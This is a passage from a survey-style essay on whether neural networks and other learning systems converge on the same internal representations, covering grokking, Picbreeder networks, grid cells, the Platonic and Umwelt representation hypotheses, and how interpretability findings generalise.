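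For multiplication, the stripes appear only after the numbers are reordered. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so every non-zero number is a power of 2, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 4 × 3 is $2^2 \times 2^3 = 2^5$, which is 2 modulo 5. Sorting the rows and columns by exponent therefore turns multiplication into modular addition.

Unlike gradient descent, this method fits its predictions without small steps, and it uses no weight decay. The gradients in step 2 describe how the output depends on the inputs, not on the weights. But the two methods may share a rule for choosing features, if gradient descent also strengthens the directions that most affect the output. When Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, the pattern in the first-layer weights had a correlation above 0.92 with the same kind of sensitivity matrix.

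The symmetry of the task gives another reason to expect waves. Raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, and one-hot encoding treats all numbers alike. A learning method that also treats them alike will tend to learn features with the same symmetry, which means stripes, and therefore waves. This argument doesn't depend on neurons or gradient descent, so it should apply to many other methods. It doesn't determine how many frequencies a system will use, which varies even among ordinary networks.

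The kernel result shows that slow improvement in the features is enough to produce grokking's late jump in accuracy. In the transformer, the jump came when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The kernel machine recalculates all its weights in every round, so it has no old weights to remove. Weight decay may still cause the jump in transformers.

### Growing a network one step at a time

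Kumar and Haupt (2025) introduced Neuron Pursuit in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*. The method is closer to ordinary training than it looks, because it does all its training by gradient descent. It starts with a single neuron in each layer and trains this tiny network, then repeatedly adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights and trains the enlarged network.

Neuron Pursuit deliberately carries out a progression seen in ordinary training. When the starting weights are very small, the loss often falls in steps, with long plateaus in between. On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but could still fall in some direction. Kumar and Haupt observed that new groups of neurons become active as the network moves from one saddle point to the next.

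Neuron Pursuit changes the network's size during training and how its starting weights are chosen, but it still fits the weights by gradient descent at every stage. If networks grown this way learn sine waves on modular addition, that is evidence that the waves don't depend on starting with hundreds of random neurons, but hardly evidence about what a search without gradient descent would find.

### Networks bred for their pictures

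The clearest case of a different search method leading to a different solution comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by small neural networks. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The site then produced the next 15 by randomly changing the parents' networks, which could mean altering a weight or adding a neuron or a connection. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. Nobody had to aim for a particular picture, and many users found something good by accident.

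Each network takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole picture, which shows its behaviour on every input on the grid. Researchers can draw each hidden neuron's activation the same way and so inspect the whole network as a set of small images, which is impossible for a language model.

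Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple from the site. They had to rewrite each bred network as a standard MLP that does the same calculation, because gradient descent got stuck on the skull's original, sparse wiring in all three attempts. They then gave each MLP new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture, using all 65,536 pixels.

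The trained and bred networks produced skulls that looked the same, but their hidden neurons looked very different. In the bred network, left–right symmetry ran from the early layers through the later ones, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The bred network needed only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network built the skull from many irregular patches, and its activations became symmetric only at the output.

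In a simplified example, two networks draw the same picture, with one eye at $x = -0.5$ and another at $x = 0.5$. The first network computes $x^2$ and draws an eye wherever this equals 0.25. The second has a separate set of neurons for each eye. Changing the number 0.25 in the first network moves both eyes, while changing a weight in the second moves only one.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the bred networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, make it wink, or swing the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers call the trained networks' organisation "fractured" because it handles one idea in several separate places, and "entangled" because parts that should be independent affect one another.

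They also ruled out two simple objections. Standard ReLU networks trained on the same pictures were also disorganised, so the unusual mix of activation functions in these networks, such as sines and bell curves, doesn't explain the disorganisation. The second objection is that the trained network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Plotting the main directions of variation made the skull network look only slightly tidier, and random changes along other directions in the weights still distorted the picture.

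### How much the comparison proves

Kumar and colleagues studied only three pictures from Picbreeder, whereas *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 9,758 images published on the site. However, Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Huizinga and colleagues (2018), which found that well-organised networks were common there. They also published all the weight changes, not just the ones they illustrated, and say they chose illustrations that showed both kinds of network at their best. But they judged the organisation by eye and did not score it.

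Bred networks should also be expected to do well on this test because of how they were selected. In every round, users chose among pictures made by randomly changing a network's weights. If most changes ruined the picture, users would have little worth choosing, and that line would probably die out. Breeding therefore favours networks whose weights can change without spoiling the picture, which is what the test measures. Gradient descent applied no such pressure, since its loss measured only how well the colours matched.

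The important difference is unlikely to be between evolution and gradient descent as such. Kumar and colleagues cite Woolley and Stanley (2011), who used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a given Picbreeder image, without people choosing which images to breed from. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. An evolutionary search for a fixed target may therefore produce disorganised networks too. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so the later networks inherited it.

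They argue that large models may have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted a collection of pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate methods for adding stationery and animals. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, perhaps because one method had replaced several or because the separate methods had all improved. Its answers alone don't show which. The three pictures show that a network can be disorganised in this way and still produce perfect outputs, but not how common this is in language models.

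### Getting gradient descent to organise a network

Two later studies tested whether gradient descent can produce networks more like the bred ones. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer depends on the wiring. When the researchers kept the special wiring of a bred network and retrained its other weights, some hidden neurons became symmetric. They also took densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left noticeably more regular patterns. Removing the same number of weights in other ways didn't have this effect. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed for each picture.

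To score organisation, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. This improves on judging by eye, but it measures robustness more than organisation, because a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes this test.

Their theory does not explain why training finds well-organised networks. They argue that nearly every accurate network of the ideal width and depth is well organised, so training has to find one. But their own formula implies that, for a picture built from seven parts with two inputs each, at most about 2 in a billion accurate networks of that size are well organised.

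Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. (Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original comparison.) They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations into a layer of only two or four neurons and then reconstruct them. The first network had to draw the butterfly while keeping its activations easy to compress. Some of the networks had far more regular and symmetric hidden neurons than ordinary training gives. The results depended on the seed and the settings, and the two networks the researchers present drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

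They then applied the same method to a transformer learning division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the transformer typically needed 98,000 steps to get 99% of unseen problems right. The best version of the new method took 8,000 steps, though each step takes more computation because the second network also has to run and learn. Part of the gain seems to come from compression of any kind, because in another version, a second network with fixed random weights cut the number of steps to 33,000. Training that network cut it further to 13,000.

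Both studies weaken the claim that gradient descent itself produces disorganised representations, since it can find more regular solutions when the wiring or the loss favours them. Neither study fully reproduced the bred networks' organisation, and both used mainly pictures of the same kind.

### Edge detectors

Brains are further from gradient descent than any of these systems. Evolution and development set up much of their wiring, experience adjusts it, and nobody has shown that brains learn by the procedure used to train artificial networks. A feature shared by a brain and an artificial network is therefore less likely to result from the training method.

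Edge detectors are the best-known example. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. Artificial image classifiers develop similar detectors in their first layer. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) notes that humans, mice and various computational models all have edge detectors. It gives the standard explanation, that they are the best way to break down natural images when neural activity uses energy.

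A 1996 experiment by Bruno Olshausen and David Field supports this explanation. They had an algorithm learn a set of basic patterns from which it could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using as few patterns as possible for each patch. Although it was not trained to recognise objects, it learned short edges at various angles and positions, much like those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to.

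Humans and mice could have inherited edge detection from shared ancestors, which weakens the comparison between them as evidence. Artificial networks have no such ancestry, although most learn from photographs that people took and chose. The agreement is also mainly about the first stage of vision. Bosch and colleagues point out that most standard image classifiers rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. They conclude that systems agree where their constraints overlap, contrary to theories that all capable learners converge on the same picture of the world. Edge detectors are compatible with both views, because nearly every visual system encounters the same statistics in small image patches.

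### Grid cells

The same kind of argument had problems when applied to grid cells. These neurons, first reported in rats in 2005, are active when the animal is at any of many places in a room that form a regular triangular lattice. Different groups of grid cells have lattices with different spacings. Each group represents the animal's position much as a frequency represents a number in modular addition, because the group's activity is the same at places a whole number of spacings apart.

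Animals can track their position by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration. In 2018, two teams (Cueva and Wei; Banino and colleagues) trained recurrent networks to do this and found units with grid-like activity. In Banino and colleagues' network, about a quarter of the units in one layer resembled grid cells. These results suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to path integration, one that both evolution and gradient descent had reached.

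Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged that conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different architectures, settings and targets. Nearly all learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended on choices unrelated to path integration, especially how the network's position output was encoded.

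In the successful set-ups, the network usually didn't report coordinates. It had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which are neurons that each respond to one location. Grids appeared reliably when each simulated cell was active at its location and suppressed in a ring around it. Such a target is a narrow bump minus a wider one. If their widths are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the strength of a wave with $k$ radians per unit of distance in this target is

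$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2},$$

which is zero for very long waves, almost zero for very short ones, and greatest when

$$k^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}.$$

If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strongest wave has a length of about 6.5 times $\sigma_1$, or 65 cm when $\sigma_1$ is 10 cm. Three such waves at 60° to one another add up to a triangular lattice. With a single bump, the strongest wave is the longest possible one, so nothing pushes the network to form a grid. The researcher therefore sets the lattice spacing by choosing the widths, and each choice gives only one spacing, whereas animals have several.

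Sorscher and colleagues had explained in 2019 how targets like this, together with activations that can't be negative, lead to triangular grids. In their reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022), they argued that their theory explained the grids' fragility. It predicted which settings would produce grids, they said, and many of the networks in the sweep used settings that it predicted would fail. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the theory matched the trained networks only loosely, and that the grids came from the targets, not from path integration.

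Both sides accept that path integration alone doesn't guarantee grid cells, so they agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. They disagree about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or were chosen because they produce grid cells. Real place cells don't obviously have the suppressed ring, so those who assume it need to provide evidence for it.

Later researchers looked for better-motivated conditions. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues dropped the place cells. They required a network to have the same activity when it reached a place by different routes, to have clearly different activity in different places, and to use its range of activity economically. Grid-like units appeared in several groups with different spacings. So grid cells may well be a good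 solution to this demanding problem of coding positions, which is much more specific than keeping track of where one is.

### When the task decides

Whether a task determines the solution depends partly on how many different networks can perform the task equally well. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied a task in which a network receives four numbers and must apply a different function to each. The obvious tidy solution is to use four separate channels, but the network could also mix the numbers in the early layers and separate them again later.

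With ordinary training the networks mixed the numbers, and they still did so when the researchers added random noise of constant size to every neuron. But when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in biological neurons, the networks formed four separate channels. For a network with one hidden layer, the average extra error due to the noise is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha},$$

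where $h_j$ is the activation of hidden neuron $j$, $W_{ij}$ is its weight to output $i$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. If $\alpha$ is 0, the noise has a constant size and the activations drop out. What remains is the same penalty as weight decay, and mixing the numbers costs nothing extra. If $\alpha$ is 1 or 2, it becomes expensive for a neuron to be active when its output weights are large, which favours neurons that respond to only one of the inputs. Adding a penalty of this form to the loss had much the same effect as the noise itself. It worked only in nonlinear networks with plenty of training data.

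All these runs used the same task, architecture and gradient descent, so a small change in the penalty on activity was enough to change the organisation. This fits the other cases, where edge detectors appear when a system has to describe natural images with limited activity, and grid cells appear when position has to be coded in a particular way. The trained skull and butterfly networks had no comparable constraint, so any arrangement that produced the right colours was good enough.

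Networks seem to need less help with modular addition, since those with one hidden layer learn waves from the complete table even without weight decay. The symmetry of the task explains this better than the need to generalise, which can't be the reason because the complete table leaves no unseen cases. The symmetry is exact and involves every number, while a skull has a single, imperfect mirror symmetry that a network can ignore without doing much worse.

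This suggests a test that uses generalisation instead of weight changes. Researchers could hide patches of one butterfly wing during training and see how the network fills them in. A network that computes both wings with the same neurons should copy the pattern from the other wing, while a patchwork network should not. If the more regular networks trained by Sheppard and colleagues passed this test and ordinary ones failed, the difference in organisation would have a practical effect that researchers could measure without judging the pictures by eye.

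## From small networks to possible minds: how far each inference reaches

Kernel machines, evolved networks and animal brains extend the comparison beyond networks trained in the usual way. But all of these systems come from Earth, and many others could exist.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman wrote a paper called "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can and can't do instead of dividing the world into things with and without minds. He expected them to find many separate divisions, not a single boundary or a smooth scale.

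Possible minds, as Shanahan (2018) describes them in *The Space of Possible Minds*, include the animal minds on Earth, minds that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every AI that people could build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) that "AI" doesn't name a natural class. Humans form one because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" groups designs only by what they are not, and two of them might differ more from each other than a person differs from a petunia. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible descriptions a trillion bits long, so a claim about all the minds among them has that many possible exceptions, whereas a claim that some kind of mind exists among them needs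 only one example to be true.

This is a good reason for caution, but the number of chances matters only if the property can vary between minds. A table of every sum of two numbers of up to 100 digits would have $10^{200}$ entries, too many to fit into a trillion bits. So any of Yudkowsky's minds that can add all these pairs correctly must use something more compact than a table. This holds for every such mind because the argument depends only on the task and the size limit. The conclusion is weak, though, because it doesn't identify the method the mind uses.

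### A selected sample

The networks that researchers have explained are a very unusual sample of this space. Nearly all consist of differentiable parts, so a tiny change in a weight has a predictable, proportionate effect on the output, and nearly all learned by gradient descent. Researchers also chose most of the tasks for their tidy solutions, and they are more likely to publish an explanation that works than a failed attempt.

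The last of these can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 networks run a tidy algorithm, and that researchers explain 80 of these and 45 of the other 900, then publish only their successes. Tidy algorithms would make up 64% of the published cases but only 10% of the networks. Nobody knows the real figures. The Alignment Research Center's account of its failure with the 432-parameter network is valuable partly because such accounts are rare.

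Large models are a selected sample too. Trott points out that most available models were built for particular research or commercial interests rather than to cover the range of possible models. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which has relied too heavily on studies of English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging, but they mention two biases that could contribute to this. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could make the systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs that suit the available computer chips also have an advantage.

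### What one network or a hundred can show

A single network can refute a claim that no network does something. For example, the Othello transformer formed a usable representation of the board from lists of moves alone. A single exception can also refute a claim about all networks, as when one-hot MLPs turned out to use every frequency in modular addition. Selection effects don't weaken these refutations, because a counterexample is valid however researchers found it.

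Estimating how common something is takes many networks. Suppose researchers train $n$ networks from different seeds and find no exceptions. If the true exception rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without an exception | Highest compatible exception rate |
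|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Nanda and colleagues repeated their tests of the rotation algorithm on four more seeds, which fits the first row. All 20 of Jeong and colleagues' runs settled on the same representation of $S_5$, which fits the second.

The calculation assumes that the test catches every exception. If it misses half of them, the limit for 100 runs rises to about 6%.

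More importantly, the limit applies only to networks with the same architecture, task, data and training method as the runs. Wu and colleagues' explanation failed to fit 45% of their networks trained on permutations of five objects, but 78% of those trained on the even permutations alone. A thousand more runs on the first task would have made the 45% estimate more precise without revealing the failure rate on the second.

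Researchers can vary the training recipe as well as the seed, but they can only sample recipes that somebody has thought of. If there are infinitely many possible minds, it isn't clear what "most minds" means. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If two odd numbers are listed after each even one, the list still includes every whole number, but only about a third of it is even. The proportion of possible minds with some property likewise depends on how someone orders or weights them, perhaps by the length of their description or by how likely people are to build them.

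So a claim about all minds needs a reason why the task or the world leaves no alternative.

### Symmetry and the many programs for one function

The most precise reasons come from symmetry. In modular addition, as with the kernel machine's striped matrices, a linear step that treats all the numbers alike can only change the strength and phase of each wave. This theorem applies to any system with such a step, whether or not the system learned the step.

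But a system doesn't have to treat the numbers alike. An ordinary computer adds 45 and 100 modulo 113 by writing them in binary, adding them with carries to get 145, and subtracting 113 to get 32. This method is always correct and uses no circles. The addition table is symmetric, so every correct system's answers are too, but the steps that produce them don't have to be. Symmetry therefore supports a claim about learners that start with no information about the order of the numbers and treat them all alike. This broad class includes many kernel machines and neural networks, but far from all minds.

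The binary adder is an example of a general problem. Every computable function has infinitely many programs. Many differ only trivially, for instance by a step that does nothing. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's bias and input weights and halving its output weights changes the parameters but not the function. Others differ substantially. One program can sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them.

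Limits on memory and time rule out some programs, such as the table of 100-digit sums, but they seldom leave only one. To show that a solution is inevitable, someone would have to rule out every alternative, or show that the alternatives need more memory or time under limits that the mind actually faces.

### Structure in data and in the physical world

Solutions might also be alike because the data has structure that any good learner would find. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a mathematical theory of training is emerging. They cite behaviour that recurs across systems as part of the evidence.

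One example is the deep linear network, a stack of layers without ReLU or any other nonlinearity. With suitable starting weights and data, it learns the patterns that link inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first, so the data determines the order. Another example is neural collapse. At the end of training, an image classifier's final hidden layer groups the images of each class tightly together, and the centres of the groups form a regular simplex, the general version of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron. Theorists have derived this shape from a standard loss function with a little weight decay.

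These explanations would let researchers predict features of networks they haven't examined, but they apply to networks trained in a particular way. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights moved a long way during training and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they changed only that constant, to 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved and the network didn't find the structure in its data.

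The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since 2021, would apply much more widely. It starts from the claim that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to things far away. A container of gas has something like $10^{23}$ molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and volume, are enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston. In symbols, if $X$ is the full state of the gas and $Y$ is the effect on the piston, there is a short summary $S(X)$ such that

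$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid S(X)).$$

A mind with limited memory does better to store the summary than the details of every molecule. A further part of the hypothesis is that human concepts are largely summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of other minds would learn roughly the same ones.

The argument doesn't depend on gradient descent, so it is one of the few that might apply to minds in general. Its weak point is the choice of $Y$, because a mind with different senses or needs may have to predict different effects, for which another summary is best. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply strong universality, because two minds can store the same summary in different forms.

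### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

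They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. It consists of separate events, and each kind of observation gives every event its own distinct record. The learner is contrastive, which means that it learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and a suitable world, its representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)} + \text{constant}.$$

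The logarithm measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs 10% of the time, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they actually occur together 2% of the time, the logarithm is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The value would be the same for photographs and written descriptions of the same events, so a learner trained on photographs and one trained on text would represent the events with the same geometry.

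Real observations don't meet this condition. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and Huh and colleagues accept that models with access to different information can't converge completely. They also limit the argument to systems that do many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. The networks for modular addition and permutations each do only one task, so the hypothesis doesn't cover them.

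The general argument from many tasks also has a gap, because each extra task can shrink the set of workable representations without ever reducing it to one.

Critics have also asked what the networks are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The formula above partly answers this objection, because it gives a definite pattern of similarities that representations could share. But Huh and colleagues present it as only one candidate, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus.

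### Disputes over measurement

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then the ten whose captions a language model represented most similarly, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. They left open whether 0.16 indicates a strong match obscured by noise or a poor match.

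*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity between models' representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' whole patterns of similarity among the inputs. For unrelated representations with $d$ dimensions, tested on $n$ inputs, the CKA score grows roughly as $d/n$, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score by luck.

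Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recalculating the score each time. If $\tau$ is a score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.30 with $\tau = 0.20$ becomes 0.125. They applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour-list overlap and language model quality stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry.

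Even the overlap in neighbours may show only rough agreement. In a collection of just 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are often not very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap was stable. They also found that, when quality is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, recent language models match vision models less closely than the earlier trend predicted.

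*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because some test for a stronger form of agreement than others. If two models agree on all distances, they must also agree on neighbours, but not the other way round. The paper also disputes parts of both critiques. It argues that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA, because it works on the best match among many layers. When Shi, Han and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They also attribute at least part of the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 to the change of scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million are much closer together than ten out of 1,024.

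Koepke and colleagues answer the second point well. Two vision models, or two language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections, so a finer scale doesn't automatically destroy agreement. The evidence therefore supports broad agreement between vision and language models about which things are similar, but counts against agreement on fine detail. Whether their overall geometry is converging remains open.

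Similarity scores have the same weakness that Olah and colleagues saw in correlations between features, because two models can group the same pictures together by different properties. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs whenever someone sees a cow, and also when they see a horse on a dark night, we can't tell from correlation whether it means "cow" or "cow or dark horse".

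The selection effects described above also apply to these comparisons. All the models learned by gradient descent, from photographs people took and text people wrote. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) adds that researchers have hardly explored the hypothesis for models that predict the effects of actions.

### Overlapping constraints

Bosch and colleagues offer the main alternative, which they call the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense, understand and act on. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where humans have three. The constraints that systems must share to agree include their senses, bodies, energy supply and goals.

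The two hypotheses explain differences between systems' representations in different ways. If all good systems approach one best representation, these differences should look like errors that shrink as the systems improve. Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences between species, between people, and between people and networks are systematic, and often useful to the system that has them. They think a bee with a bigger brain and more experience still wouldn't represent the world as a human does.

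That prediction is plausible but untested, and evidence from existing animals can't refute a claim about what happens in the limit of great capacity and varied experience. The problem with the Umwelt hypothesis is that almost any agreement can be explained after the fact by some shared constraint. It would be more convincing if researchers listed the constraints of several new systems in advance and predicted which systems would turn out alike. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few representations may be very widespread. For example, sight, touch and echolocation all give information about solid objects that block the way.

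### Shared representations and shared goals

Even if all capable minds represented the world in the same way, they could want different things. A standard model of decision-making keeps the two apart. An agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $s$, and $U(s)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Two agents can have identical probabilities and opposite values. The arguments for convergence concern the probabilities, and the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues contains nothing that corresponds to $U$.

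A tiger and a deer both need to keep track of the distance between them, but the tiger is trying to reduce it and the deer to increase it. Similarly, the Othello transformer's representation of the board would be equally useful to a player trying to win and to one trying to lose.

Goals influence representations, since an animal has little reason to track things that never affect it. Shared representations are therefore some evidence that two systems have goals involving related parts of the world, but not that they want the same outcome. An AI system could represent human values accurately without sharing them, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants without wanting the victim to get it.

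Shared concepts would still give people who want to check an AI system's goals a better idea of what to look for inside it. This is a large part of why the natural abstraction hypothesis appeals to alignment researchers.

### Toy networks as test cases

Toy networks can be useful even if their algorithms appear in no other networks. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to solve exactly and helps physicists know what to look for in more complicated atoms.

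Toy networks are also useful for testing methods, because researchers can check the results against a known answer. When researchers repeated the coset interventions on modular addition, they found that a network can pass them without using exact cosets. Tests on artificial data with known features showed that sparse autoencoders can find the right region of activation space and still miss the individual features in it. A method that fails where the answer is known deserves little trust elsewhere, but success on a toy network is weaker evidence, because larger models may have complications that the toy lacks.

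Small networks aren't always simpler, either. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted settings, because it describes averages over many weights and examples. By the same reasoning, some regularities of large networks may not show up in a network with 32 parameters.

### Stating what should generalise

Trott describes five dimensions along which a finding might generalise, and proposes that researchers say which of them they expect their finding to hold along. Induction heads generalise well along most of the five.

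| Dimension | What two networks would share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A part that does the same job | Found in models of many sizes |
| Development | The stage of training at which it appears | Similar across models |
| Position | The layer it is in, or how far through the network that is | Similar relative positions |
| Relations | Its connections to other parts | Reads from a previous-token head |
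| Configuration | A region or shape in the weights or activations | No claim |

Trott treats the fourth entry as true by definition, but GPT-2 seems to have induction heads that work through copied positions instead. So whether a finding generalises on that dimension depends on whether researchers define an induction head by its behaviour or by its wiring.

One objection is that automated tools could soon examine every new model directly, so nobody would need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would then have a vast number of separate results and would still need a way to describe how the models resemble one another. The long-term aim is a classification that predicts which models will share a mechanism, and on which dimensions.

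A claim in this form also needs to be about a defined population of networks. For modular addition, the claim might be that one-layer transformers trained with weight decay and a prime modulus will combine waves of a few frequencies, and that these frequencies will vary with the random seed. Another researcher could test each part of this claim.

The framework is less useful for systems less like transformers. A kernel machine has no layers, so position doesn't apply, and a hand-written program has no stages of training. Function still applies, but it doesn't distinguish the binary adder from the rotation network, which have the same function but use different algorithms.
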